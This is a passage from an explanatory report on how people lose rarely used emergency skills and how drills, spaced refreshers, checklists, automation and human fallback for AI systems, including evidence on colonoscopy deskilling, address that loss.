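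Rohrer and colleagues tried longer gaps. They had 130 students learn which countries ten cities were in, with either 5 or 20 rounds of practice. A week later, the students with 20 rounds remembered 70% of the countries and the others 31%. After nine weeks the figures were 24% and 17%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, so the extra practice had almost no lasting benefit.

People may forget city names faster than procedures, but the artillery soldiers who received extra training had also lost their advantage by about four months. Overlearning probably suits a skill that someone may need in the next few weeks, but it is a poor substitute for a refresher later in the year.

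### Spreading practice out

Splitting the same amount of practice into separate sessions usually helps people remember more. Donovan and Radosevich (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect*, combined 63 studies and found an average advantage of 0.46 standard deviations, though it depended on the type of task. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006) reviewed 317 experiments, mostly on remembering words and facts, and found that the longer people need to retain the material, the longer the best gap between sessions.

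This suggests long gaps between emergency training sessions, but a beginner who waits months for the second lesson is unprepared in the meantime. In *Personalized Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2022) gave some nursing students four CPR sessions 1 or 7 days apart, and others four sessions 30 or 90 days apart. The students with short gaps did better at the fourth session, but their chest compressions got worse over the next three or six months, while those of the students with long gaps held steady.

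According to the paper's abstract, the long gaps gave better results by then, but the paper's analysis found no significant difference between the two groups, either then or a year later. Four sessions 90 days apart take nine months, so the students with short gaps reached the same level much sooner. Oermann and colleagues recommend starting with sessions days apart and then moving to refreshers months apart.

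How well people do on the last day of a course can mislead trainers about how long the skill will last. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) notes that instructors who never see their trainees again tend to assume that whatever produces good performance in training will also produce lasting skill. The problem is worst in organisations such as the military, where different people run the initial training and the refreshers.

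Ending a course with a practical test may help people retain the skills. *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions* describes an experiment in which medical students who were tested on their resuscitation skills straight after a course later did better than students who had covered the same material without the test. Very few studies have examined this effect for practical skills, but most courses need a test anyway.

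### Varied and unannounced drills

Varied practice helped the pilots in Landman's experiment land with a failing engine and rudder, but evidence from other fields is limited. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of selected motor learning principles* found two studies, with 31 participants in all, that compared practising surgical tasks in mixed order with practising them one at a time. Mixed practice was better by 0.63 standard deviations, but the difference could be due to chance. Both studies tested people within five minutes of practice, so they don't show whether any benefit lasts.

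The case for varying drills therefore rests mainly on helping people recognise an emergency in its different forms.

Unannounced drills have a similar purpose, because they make people notice the emergency for themselves. The experiments on surprise show that an announced test can make people look readier than they are, which is a good reason to use unannounced drills as tests. It is much less clear whether they also preserve skills better than announced drills. But staff who have had many unannounced drills may mistake a real alarm for another drill.

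### Rehearsing in the mind, and just before duty

Mental rehearsal, which means going through a procedure in the imagination, costs almost nothing and needs no equipment. *Does Mental Practice Enhance Performance?*, a 1994 meta-analysis by Driskell, Copper and Moran, found that mental rehearsal improves performance, though less than physical practice does, and that the benefit halves in about two weeks. Mental rehearsal worked better for tasks with a large mental component, which many emergency procedures have.

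The main risk of mental rehearsal is that people practise their own mistakes. A miner who has forgotten the nose clip will also leave it out when imagining the procedure, and nothing will reveal the error. Rehearsing with the written procedure at hand should prevent this, but it won't teach anyone how breathing through the set feels.

Both mental rehearsal and overlearning fade within weeks, so they are best used just before a period of duty. If a ship's doctor refreshes a procedure on the day of departure and the voyage is shorter than t, the formula gives zero. Such a refresher can be very short. After eight weeks without practice, the reservists who had stopped training after one perfect run needed only 2.4 attempts on average to do another, and a perfect run took about three minutes. Timing a refresher this way does little for a teacher who knows CPR, because a teacher has no particular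 period of duty to prepare for.

### Practising alone or as a team

Getting a whole crew together is often the hardest part of arranging a drill, so it matters whether people can refresh a team skill on their own. The oil rig experiment provides some evidence that they can. In team missions, each of the three students controlled either the rig workers, the helicopters or the boats, while in individual missions one student controlled all of them.

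At the return session, teams whose members first ran a mission alone scored 35 points below their end-of-training average of 234. Teams that began together scored 93 points below their average of 207. Playing as a team first did not help individuals, who lost about 54 points either way.

Arthur and colleagues think this is because a student working alone had to practise all three roles, while a student on a team mission practised only one. If so, practising alone will help most when it also covers colleagues' jobs, and a pump operator who rehearses only the pump would benefit less.

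The finding was unexpected, and Arthur and colleagues say that other researchers need to repeat it. It comes from 17 teams that started individually and 10 that started together, all students who did not otherwise work with one another. The teams that started individually also had one more practice mission before their team test. A fairer comparison would have given the other ten a practice mission together first.

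The experiment also does not show that crews can stop drilling together. Arthur and colleagues describe earlier laboratory work on three-person drone crews, in which differences in how the members interacted explained more of the team's decline than their individual competence did. There is too little other research to settle the question. When Arthur and colleagues searched for work on skill decay since 2012, they found 67 papers on individuals and three on teams.

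### Letting a model set the next session

People forget at different rates, so a fixed schedule trains some of them too often and others too rarely. The US Air Force's Predictive Performance Equation tries to estimate each person's rate from their past scores. It first calculates the strength of the skill:

strength = N^c × A^(−d)

N is the number of times the person has practised, and A is the average age of that practice, weighted towards recent sessions. The constant c sets how much each repetition adds, and d sets how fast the skill fades. Spacing the sessions out makes d smaller. As the practice ages from 30 days to 180, for example, strength falls by 30% if d is 0.2 but by only 16% if d is 0.1.

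An S-shaped curve then turns strength into a predicted score. A scheduling program fits the equations to a person's results, works out when the score will drop to the pass mark, and books the next session for that date. After each session it repeats the calculation with the new result.

Oermann and colleagues tested such a scheduling program in the second part of their CPR study. After the four initial sessions, students had refreshers for a year, either every three months, every six months or at intervals set by the program. It was designed to keep each student's compression score at 75 out of 100 or higher, and could set intervals from a week to six months.

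At the end of the year, the students on personal schedules scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on compressions than those who had practised every six months. They did about as well as those who had practised every three months, with an average of 3.3 sessions instead of 4. Their scores also varied less, so fewer students were far below the target. About half of them needed only two sessions, while 4% needed the maximum of ten.

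The smaller spread is the most attractive result for an employer, because a good average does little for a patient whose nurse is the weakest in the group. But timing may explain some of it. The program brought struggling students back after as little as a week, so some of them may have practised shortly before the final test, while students on the three-month schedule had last practised about three months before it.

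The trial also does not establish whether the equations are necessary. The gaps that the program set before the first follow-up test clustered around the two extremes, seven days and six months. A trainer could produce much the same pattern with a simple rule that brings trainees back in a week if they fail and in six months if they pass comfortably. Oermann and colleagues did not compare the program with such a rule.

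Of the 475 students who began the study, 225 finished. Most of the others dropped out because they graduated and moved away. The program did not take rescue breaths into account, and the personal schedules showed no clear advantage for that skill. Laerdal, which makes the manikins, funded the study, and three of the study's five authors are named as inventors on the program's patents.

A manikin scores each attempt exactly. Most rare procedures have no comparable measure, and an operator who practises responding to a gas leak once a year produces too few results to train a model. Oermann and colleagues report that the method works well where measurements are objective and precise. For other procedures, the simple rule may be the best available version of the method.

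### Can people tell that they have lost a skill?

Just before the final test, Schendel and Hagman asked the reservists how many attempts they would need to get back to a perfect run. The group's average error was only 0.03 attempts, but individual soldiers' predictions were almost unrelated to the number they turned out to need (a correlation of 0.08). This suggests that employers can't rely on staff to ask for a refresher when they need one, and so still need models or retests.

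The reservists needed only about two attempts on average, so their predictions could do little to distinguish the rusty from the competent. Predictions might have matched performance more closely on a harder task. The result suggests that a trainer could use soldiers' estimates to decide how long to book the range for, but not who can skip training.

Private pilots may underestimate how much practice they need. *Irregularity of Flight and Slow-Flight Practice* (2025) cites earlier research in which pilots quickly lost the skill of flying safely at low speed if they flew less than about 51 hours in eight months. General Aviation News (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of pilots believed they flew enough to be safe, but only 25% met the 51-hour threshold. Most thought 36 to 50 hours a year was enough.

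The article treats the 51 hours as a yearly figure, which doesn't fit the survey's results. Half the pilots reported flying at least 60 hours a year, so well over 25% would have passed. Flying 51 hours in eight months is equivalent to about 77 a year, which fits much better. Either way, the survey compares pilots' beliefs with a rule of thumb, and nobody tested whether the confident pilots could still fly slowly.

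A licence is not a reliable guide to current knowledge either. Casner, Heraldez and Jones gave ten questions from the FAA's knowledge test for private pilots to 60 pilots, who averaged 74.8%. The pass mark for the full test is 70%, so many of them probably scored close to or below that. The ambulance staff who practised monthly felt about as confident as those who had trained once a year, although they performed better. The evidence is patchy, but all of it favours testing people over asking them how confident they are.

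### How nuclear plants and airlines do it

Few people practise for rare failures as much as nuclear plant operators do. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing rules (10 CFR Part 55), they train continuously in cycles of up to two years and must pass an operating test every year and a written exam in each cycle. They must practise for some events, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, every year, and for others, such as a control rod in the wrong position, every two years. A plant can instead set its own frequencies through an approved analysis of the job.

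Under the same rules, operators who have not worked enough shifts in a calendar quarter must complete a 40-hour supervised refresher before they can return to the controls.

Airlines also train and check pilots at fixed intervals. Under the traditional US rules, captains take a proficiency check every year, with another check or a simulator session about halfway between. European airlines normally check their pilots every six months, and spread practice for the major system failures over a three-year programme.

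A pilot can therefore train in the simulator every six months and still go three years without practising a particular failure. With a t of six months, the formula gives 83% for that failure and 0% for an engine failure on take-off, which pilots practise at almost every check. The captain of Air France 447 had last practised unreliable airspeed almost 15 months earlier, despite a busy training schedule. Employers should measure T as the time between drills of the same procedure, not between training days.

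The 83% figure is too pessimistic if practising one failure also helps with others, as it probably does for general skills such as sharing out tasks. It is more realistic for steps specific to a single procedure.

### What practice costs

Drilling every procedure often enough would take more time than most employers can spare. If a plant has 20 kinds of emergency and each needs an hour's drill twice a year, every operator spends 40 hours a year on drills, a full working week. Procedures that leave no time to consult a checklist should get priority, especially if they include steps that nothing prompts the operator to take.

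Repeated drills can also raise crews' scores without making them much readier for situations they haven't drilled, because they learn which failure the instructor prefers and what comes next. This may have raised the scores of the ambulance teams that practised monthly. Trainers can guard against it by reserving a few scenarios for tests.

Drills can themselves injure or kill people. In a 2001 review, the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that accidents with lifeboats and their launching gear had killed 12 seafarers and injured 87 people over ten years. All of these accidents happened during training or testing, and they accounted for 16% of the deaths on merchant ships in that period.

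A live drill can easily cost more lives than it saves when the emergency is rare. A crew that meets a certain fire once in 50 years and drills twice a year will hold 100 drills for every fire. Suppose all this practice lowers each member's chance of dying in the fire by 10 percentage points. The break-even risk for each member in each drill is then:

0.10 / 100 = 1 in 1,000

Most drills are far safer than that, but the margin shrinks quickly if the emergency is rarer or the practice helps less. If the fire comes once in 500 years and practice lowers the risk of death by only one percentage point, the limit is 1 in 100,000. At that level it makes sense to practise the dangerous steps in a simulator, or with the lifeboat still secured to the ship, even if this makes the drill less realistic.

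## Can checklists and equipment design replace remembered skill?

Few employers can drill every rare procedure often enough, so many also give people written steps to follow. A checklist or other job aid removes most of the need to recall the steps, which people can forget between drills. They still have to notice the emergency, recognise what kind it is and carry out the actions, and they also have to find the right page.

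The Army's retention questionnaire used its developers' estimate of how much an excellent job aid helps, but trials of emergency checklists measure the benefit directly.

### Crisis checklists in simulated emergencies

In the best-known trial, Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals through 106 simulated emergencies. According to NEJM Clinician, these included severe allergic reactions, air bubbles in the bloodstream, heavy bleeding and malignant hyperthermia, a rare and dangerous reaction to anaesthetic drugs. Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its emergencies with a set of checklists and the other half from memory.

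Teams missed 23% of the lifesaving steps when they worked from memory and 6% when they had the checklists. Every team did better with the checklists, and 97% of participants said that if they were the patient, they would want staff to use the checklists.

Ho and Succi (2013), in *Surgical crisis checklists improve performance during operating room crisis simulations*, point out that surgeons were absent from most sessions, though nurses and anaesthetists were responsible for most of the steps the researchers counted. A more serious limitation is that the trial measured steps in a simulator, not patient outcomes.

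Other simulations had similar results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* describes two of them. On a surgical ward, a job aid cut the share of critical steps staff missed from 33% to 10%. In intensive care, staff completed nine key items instead of seven.

The benefit was smaller among less experienced doctors. *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids* (Sellmann, Alchab and colleagues, 2022) tested 80 teams of doctors in Germany, most of whom were early in their specialist training. Half the teams received a folder covering ten emergencies, with a short briefing just before they started. Each team then faced three emergencies in a row. The share of critical steps that teams missed or got wrong was only 9 percentage points lower with the folder.

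Many teams never opened it. They used the right page in 63 of the 120 emergencies for which they had the folder, and the wrong page in five. In 41 they did not use the folder at all, and the researchers excluded the other 11 because an instructor had to step in. When teams used the right page, they failed on 43% of the steps, compared with 60% for teams without a folder. If the folder made no difference in the other emergencies, the overall benefit should be:

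17 points × 63/120 ≈ 9 points

This matches the overall result, but the 17 points may overstate the folder's effect, because teams chose whether to open it and better organised teams may have been more likely to.

Teams that used the wrong page scored lower than teams with no folder, partly because the researchers automatically gave a zero to any team that picked the wrong page.

A third trial found almost no benefit from checklists. *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* (Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues, 2021) describes 100 simulations at 22 Swedish primary care centres, where staff used their own equipment. In 45 of the simulations, staff had checklists on large wall posters and on the emergency trolley. The checklists made no difference to whether staff carried out the five treatments each patient needed. Staff with checklists gave one treatment,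 sugar for a patient in a coma, about two minutes sooner. But the researchers compared the times for ten treatments, so there was about a 40% chance of at least one such result even if the checklists had no effect.

Both groups had just heard a 40-minute lecture on emergency treatment, so the checklists had less to add. The main obstacle was the equipment. Staff had trouble finding the concentrated sugar solution in 9 of 49 simulations. They used the adrenaline auto-injector, a spring-loaded pen for severe allergic reactions, 37 times, 28 of them incorrectly. In 14 of those 28 cases they left the cap on, and in seven they held the pen upside down (one case involved both mistakes).

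Staff who drew up the adrenaline themselves injected it correctly eight times out of nine, although manufacturers design auto-injectors to be simpler than a syringe. The teams chose their own method, so this is not a fair comparison. Still, these staff were probably used to giving injections with a syringe, and the auto-injector replaced a familiar skill with an unfamiliar one. A checklist that tells staff to "give adrenaline" does not help them with the cap or the needle.

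### Do people use checklists in real emergencies?

Clebone, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?*, surveyed the anaesthesia department of a Chicago hospital before and after it put emergency cards in the top drawer of every anaesthesia machine and gave lectures on how to use them. Staff reported 335 critical events in all and had used a job aid in about 7% of them. The rate was 6% before the cards arrived and 9% afterwards, which was no real improvement.

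The cards improved access. Staff gave "not available" as a reason for not using an aid 50 times before the change and 17 times after it. But the most common reason, given 60 times before and 57 times after, was that they did not need an aid, usually because they already knew what to do.

They may often have been right. Many of the events, such as low blood pressure, were fairly routine for an anaesthetist, and the department had made no card for some of them. The 7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often staff would use a card in an emergency they had never seen. Even so, if an aid reduces errors by 17 points when people use it, and they use it 7% of the time, the average reduction is about one point.

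Experienced staff also use the cards differently from pilots. Clebone and colleagues explain that two pilots with the same training usually work through a checklist in order, while anaesthetists look up one thing, such as a drug dose. In 30% of the events where staff used an aid, they said they turned to it after the first critical steps. An aid for experienced staff should make the dose easy to find, whereas a beginner needs to know what to do first.

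Staff can also be reluctant to use a checklist for social reasons. *Getting ON-TRAC, a team-centred design study of a reflexivity aid* lists fear of appearing unprofessional among the drawbacks of job aids. Practising with the checklist in ordinary drills should help, because staff then see senior colleagues reading from it.

Published reports describe successes with emergency manuals in real operating rooms. *Simulation Competition Enhances Emergency Manual Uses During Actual Critical Events*, for example, reports that a manual helped a team save a four-month-old baby with malignant hyperthermia. But doctors are more likely to write up a rescue than a case in which nobody opened the manual, so such reports cannot show how often manuals help.

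### Prompts for untrained rescuers

Prompts designed for untrained members of the public show how much an aid can do without remembered skill. An automated external defibrillator checks the heart's rhythm, determines whether a shock is needed and gives the user spoken instructions.

In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons* (2005), Beckers, Fries and colleagues gave a training version of such a device to 236 new medical students, about 12% of whom had earlier medical training. Without any instruction, 96% delivered a shock, taking 81 seconds on average, and 86% placed the pads correctly. A week later, after a 15-minute lecture, the average time to shock was 57 seconds.

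The results are impressive, given that most of the students had never done the task. However, the researchers had put the device in front of each student and told them that the patient was unconscious and not breathing, whereas a bystander in a shopping centre has to work that out and then find a defibrillator.

A telephone dispatcher can help with recognition too by asking whether the patient is awake and breathing normally. In a study of nearly 2,400 emergency calls in North Carolina, bystanders gave CPR to about 10% of patients without a dispatcher's help and to more than 40% with it, according to HealthDay's *Folks who encountered a victim of cardiac arrest were much more likely* (2024).

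Survival also seems to improve when dispatchers coach callers through cardiopulmonary resuscitation. Eberhard, Linderoth and colleagues (2021) reviewed 14 observational studies in *Impact of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation on neurologically intact survival*. The table shows the median share of patients who survived and could still live independently.

| Before the ambulance arrived | At hospital discharge (four studies) | After one month (three studies) |
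|---|---|---|
| Bystander started CPR unaided | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| Bystander gave CPR with a dispatcher's instructions | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| No CPR | 4.4% | 2.5% |

The gap between the first two rows may have little to do with the quality of the instructions. People who start CPR unaided usually start sooner, and more of them have probably taken a course. The middle row also leaves out callers who heard the instructions and did not act on them. In the five studies that counted this, about 70% of attempts to instruct a caller led to CPR.

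Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?*, analysed recordings of 200 Scottish calls in which the dispatcher gave CPR instructions. Callers started CPR in 94% of them, but the median time between the dispatcher identifying the cardiac arrest and the first compression was 151 seconds. Callers who worried that the patient was too heavy took 136 seconds to lay the patient flat, compared with 33 for the others. Those who said they did not know how to do CPR took 127 seconds to begin after the instruction, compared with 49. Clearer wording might help the second group, but it will not remove the physical difficulty of moving a heavy patient.

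An aid that people have to look at can slow them down. Thepmanee, Papukdee and Klaiangthong (2026), in *Effect of a smartphone application on dispatcher-assisted CPR and AED response*, randomly gave half of 190 trained students an app with CPR guidance and a map of defibrillators. In a simulated cardiac arrest, the students with the app recognised the problem about 8 seconds sooner but then took 14 seconds longer to start CPR, so they started about 6 or 7 seconds later overall. Dispatchers who used the same app got CPR started about half a minute sooner. A dispatcher can presumably spare more attention for a screen than someone treating the patient can.

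ILCOR's *EIT 2025 Supplementary Table S1*, a list of recommendations from the international committee behind resuscitation guidelines, suggests job aids for healthcare professionals during resuscitation but does not recommend them for lay people starting CPR. Both recommendations are weak, and the evidence for the first is of very low certainty.

Software may eventually give the spoken instructions. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* compared an AI system, ChatCPR, with dispatchers on 12 recorded emergency calls. The dispatchers' instructions covered 85% of the basic steps in the guidelines and 63% of the more advanced ones, while ChatCPR's covered 100% and 99%. But the comparison scored only the instructions, not how bystanders carried them out. The dispatchers were also handling real callers, and may have left out some steps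 because a frightened caller had no time to hear them. A trial in which people follow the instructions on a manikin would be a better test.

### Nuclear procedures that start from symptoms

In all of these examples, the aid is useful only once somebody knows what the emergency is. The nuclear industry tried to reduce that dependence after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission that investigated the accident concluded that equipment faults started it and human errors made it much worse. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

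Before the accident, plants had a separate procedure for each event that engineers had analysed, such as a broken pipe. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, explains that workers had to diagnose the cause before they knew which steps to follow. Even with the right diagnosis, the procedure was little help if the equipment it relied on was broken. Two faults at once, or a fault that nobody had analysed, could leave workers without a suitable procedure.

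Operators using symptom-based procedures start by checking a short list of conditions that keep the reactor safe, such as whether the nuclear reaction has stopped, water covers the core and heat is leaving it. If the water level is low, they add water, whatever caused the loss. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, the aim is to let operators respond without relying on memorised responses or first spending time on a diagnosis.

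This changes the operators' task, but they still have to read the instruments correctly, notice when a condition changes and move to the right part of the procedure. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* concluded that the approach could work in theory but raised the concern that operators might respond ineffectively when different accidents have similar symptoms. False readings are also a danger, because a procedure that starts from the water level depends on a working gauge.

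Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, watched crews from two plants use written procedures to handle difficult simulated accidents. In some cases the procedures did not fully fit the situation, and the crews coped because they had worked out what was happening.

Some plants keep both kinds of procedure. *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, by Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, describes one track at Point Lepreau in Canada for events whose cause the operators recognise and another for when critical safety measurements go outside their limits. Crews can save time if they diagnose the event correctly, and they still have a procedure to follow if they don't.

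### Fewer memory items in the cockpit

Airlines and aircraft manufacturers have moved many emergency steps from memory to checklists, and now require pilots to memorise steps mainly for emergencies that leave no time to read. Modern airliners also help pilots find the right steps. An Airbus, for example, can display them on a screen when it detects a fault. This works only if the computers can identify the fault, and on Air France 447 none of the messages identified the real problem.

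When the airspeed readings fail, Airbus's Back-Up Speed Scale replaces the speed display with a coloured band, which the computers calculate mainly from the angle at which the wing meets the air. The pilot adjusts the nose angle and engine thrust to keep a marker in the green part of the band. A pilot who has forgotten the correct nose angle can therefore still fly at a safe speed.

Pilots still have to realise that all three sources of air data are unreliable, because in the original design the scale appears only after they have switched off all three. Airbus also told A330 crews to use the scale only below 25,000 feet, so it would not have been available to the crew of flight 447 in the first minute, when they most needed a simple target.

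### When a job aid fails

People can pick the wrong checklist or not realise they need one. In *Inhospital cardiac arrest*, a study of unannounced hospital drills, staff diagnosed the cardiac arrest incorrectly in a third of the simulations, and most of those who checked for breathing did not open the airway first. A wrong choice can also be hard to correct, because a team following one checklist may stop looking for signs that it does not fit. Putting two or three confirming signs at the top of each checklist could help the team notice the mistake.

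Some emergencies, including the one on Air France 447, leave almost no time to read a checklist. The Chicago staff cited lack of time 33 times as a reason for not using an aid.

Adding checklists makes each one harder to find. A folder of ten is quick to search, but a folder of a hundred needs an index, which people can use only if they have some idea of what is wrong. Layout also matters. *A Comparative Analysis of the Impact of Two Different Cognitive Aid Bundle* cites an experiment in which teams did better with a list that ran straight down the page than with one that branched. It cites another in which paper and digital versions worked equally well.

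Checklists also go out of date. Suppose a plant has 50 of them, each of which becomes wrong about once in five years because someone moves a valve or changes a telephone number. If the plant reviews them every two years and the changes come at random, about nine of the 50 (18%) will be wrong at any time. Operators who no longer remember the procedure are the least likely to notice the errors. Using the real checklist in every drill would reveal many of them.

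### Removing the human step

If people forget the steps and don't open the checklist, engineers can try to make the equipment act by itself, as Bainbridge wanted for the fastest failures.

Beckers and colleagues tested a small version of the idea by giving half of their students a defibrillator that delivered the shock automatically and the other half one with a shock button. The automatic model was about eight seconds slower in the first test, and a built-in delay accounted for only three of those seconds. In the second test, three of the 118 students with the automatic model failed to give a shock. Confused by the voice prompts, they tried to press a shock button and switched the device off instead. Nobody using the model with a shock button failed. The three failures could be due to chance, but they show how removing a step that people expect can create a new mistake.

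The broader objection is that automation moves the rare failure somewhere else. If a valve closes automatically in a gas leak, the operator no longer has to close it, but someone has to design the valve, maintain it and cope when it sticks. That person will have even less experience of the emergency.

The objection is correct, but the new failure may be much rarer than the old one. Suppose a plant has a serious leak once every ten years. If operators working from memory fail to isolate 40% of leaks, the plant has one failure every 25 years on average. If an automatic valve fails in 1% of leaks, the plant has one failure every 1,000 years, even if the operators have forgotten everything and can never step in.

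Everything then depends on the 1%. An unused valve can jam without anyone noticing, much as an unused skill can fade. If it jams once in 20 years on average and technicians test it every T years, the chance that it is jammed when a leak comes is roughly:

(1/20) × T/2

With a test every year, this is 2.5%, or one failure in 400 years. With a test every five years, it is about 12%, or one failure in 80 years. Valve tests have replaced operator drills, and a plant that neglected its drills may also neglect its tests.

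The calculation also assumes that the leak and the jammed valve have separate causes, but an explosion might both break a pipe and cut the power to the valve. On flight 447, the pilots lost both their speed readings and the automatic protection against stalling because of the same ice.

Full automation is easiest to defend where a false activation does little harm. Closing a gas valve unnecessarily may stop production for a day, which is a small loss compared with the benefit of stopping real leaks. An aircraft has no equally safe state to fall back on, and an automatic system that wrongly pushes its nose down can kill everyone on board.

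### Choosing between memory, aid and automation

The choice depends largely on how much time people have and how easily they can recognise the emergency. A job aid can work only if:

time to recognise + time to find the steps + time to carry them out < time available

Suppose operators need 30 seconds to recognise a leak, 40 to fetch a folder and find the page, and 60 to close the valves. The total of 130 seconds is too long if the gas reaches an ignition source after 120. A label beside the valves might cut the search to five seconds and the total to 95. A timed, unannounced drill would show whether these estimates are realistic.

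| | Easy to recognise | Hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **No time to read** | A few memory items, with frequent practice, or automation if a false activation does little harm | Automation, or one simple action that is safe in several emergencies |
| **Time to read** | A checklist at the place where people need it | A symptom-based procedure, with practice in recognising varied cases |

The top right box is the most dangerous, because neither a checklist nor ordinary drills help much there. If engineers cannot automate the response reliably, the best substitute is an action people can take before they know what is wrong, such as setting a known nose angle and thrust. The action has to be simple enough to remember after a year without practice, and it should give them enough time to open the checklist.

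## Can people be relied on to take over when an AI system fails?

Organisations that hand work to an AI system often keep people in reserve in case it fails. These people may have two quite different jobs. One is to carry out a fallback branch, which is a part of a plan prepared for use only if a stated failure occurs. For example, hospital staff might order medicines by telephone when the ordering software stops. The other is to judge whether the AI system has chosen the right branch, such as when it responds to a shortage by ordering a substitute drug.

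| | Doing the work by hand | Judging the AI's choice |
|---|---|---|
| **How the failure appears** | Usually obvious, because the system stops | Often hidden, because the system keeps running and its output looks normal |
| **Skills needed** | Remembering the steps, using the tools, working fast enough | Knowing what a good choice looks like, forming an independent opinion, being willing to overrule the system |
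| **What routine supervision keeps in practice** | Very little | Familiarity with normal output, but seldom disagreement |

People who approve orders all day get no practice at placing them, much as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. Supervising does more to maintain their judgement, but this benefit shrinks as the system improves. If a supervisor reviews 10,000 orders a year and one in 1,000 is seriously wrong, the supervisor has ten chances a year to catch a mistake. If a better version of the system makes one such mistake in 20,000 orders, the supervisor gets one chance every two years.

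### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling, the loss of human skill caused by handing a task to a machine, comes from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics then switched the system on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

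The researchers compared roughly three months before the change with three months after it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, doctors' detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The decline remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex. Doctors still found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

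This is probably not skill decay in the usual sense, because the doctors still did almost half of their later colonoscopies without AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could truly lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues likewise suspect that doctors became less focused without AI. They cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was helping, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor used to waiting for a marker may search less thoroughly without one, but could perhaps correct this as soon as a colleague pointed it out.

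Osmani also points to the workload. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and the true increase was probably larger, because the second figure leaves out the first 100 that each clinic performed after it introduced the AI. Poland had suspended its national screening programme, which gave the clinics room for more patients from their waiting lists. Tired or hurried doctors might miss more, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

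The last row of the table supports this doubt. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, AI should have made up for some or all of it, and perhaps raised detection above the old level. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already suffered. But a busier schedule or a different mix of patients would also lower detection both with and without AI.

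In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less and pay more attention to others. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that staff need when AI is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors call the study hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

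### After the AI was gone

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a takeover because it removed the AI altogether. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

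| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after losing access to the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days during the period when researchers measured their unaided performance on others.

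The AI did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The result is also compatible with a moderate loss, because the range of uncertainty includes a fall in detection from 28% to about 23%. Among the less experienced doctors, two years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

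The trial also averaged each doctor's results over the whole final phase, which for some lasted more than 250 colonoscopies. If one of those doctors searched poorly in the first ten and then recovered, the average would barely change. The result is therefore more reassuring for a hospital that gives up AI permanently than for one whose system fails for an afternoon.

There is little other direct evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors may have been improving for other reasons during that time. On present evidence, using AI may make experienced doctors less careful when they work without it, but nobody has shown that it destroys their skill.

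### Skills that nobody learned

People who start work after an AI system arrives may never learn to do the job without it, in which case refresher training would have no earlier skill to restore. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who rely on markers will not develop the systematic search habits of good endoscopists.

AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI with others who had trained conventionally, after both groups had started working independently. The AI-trained group had better quality measures. But the study included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could easily account for the result.

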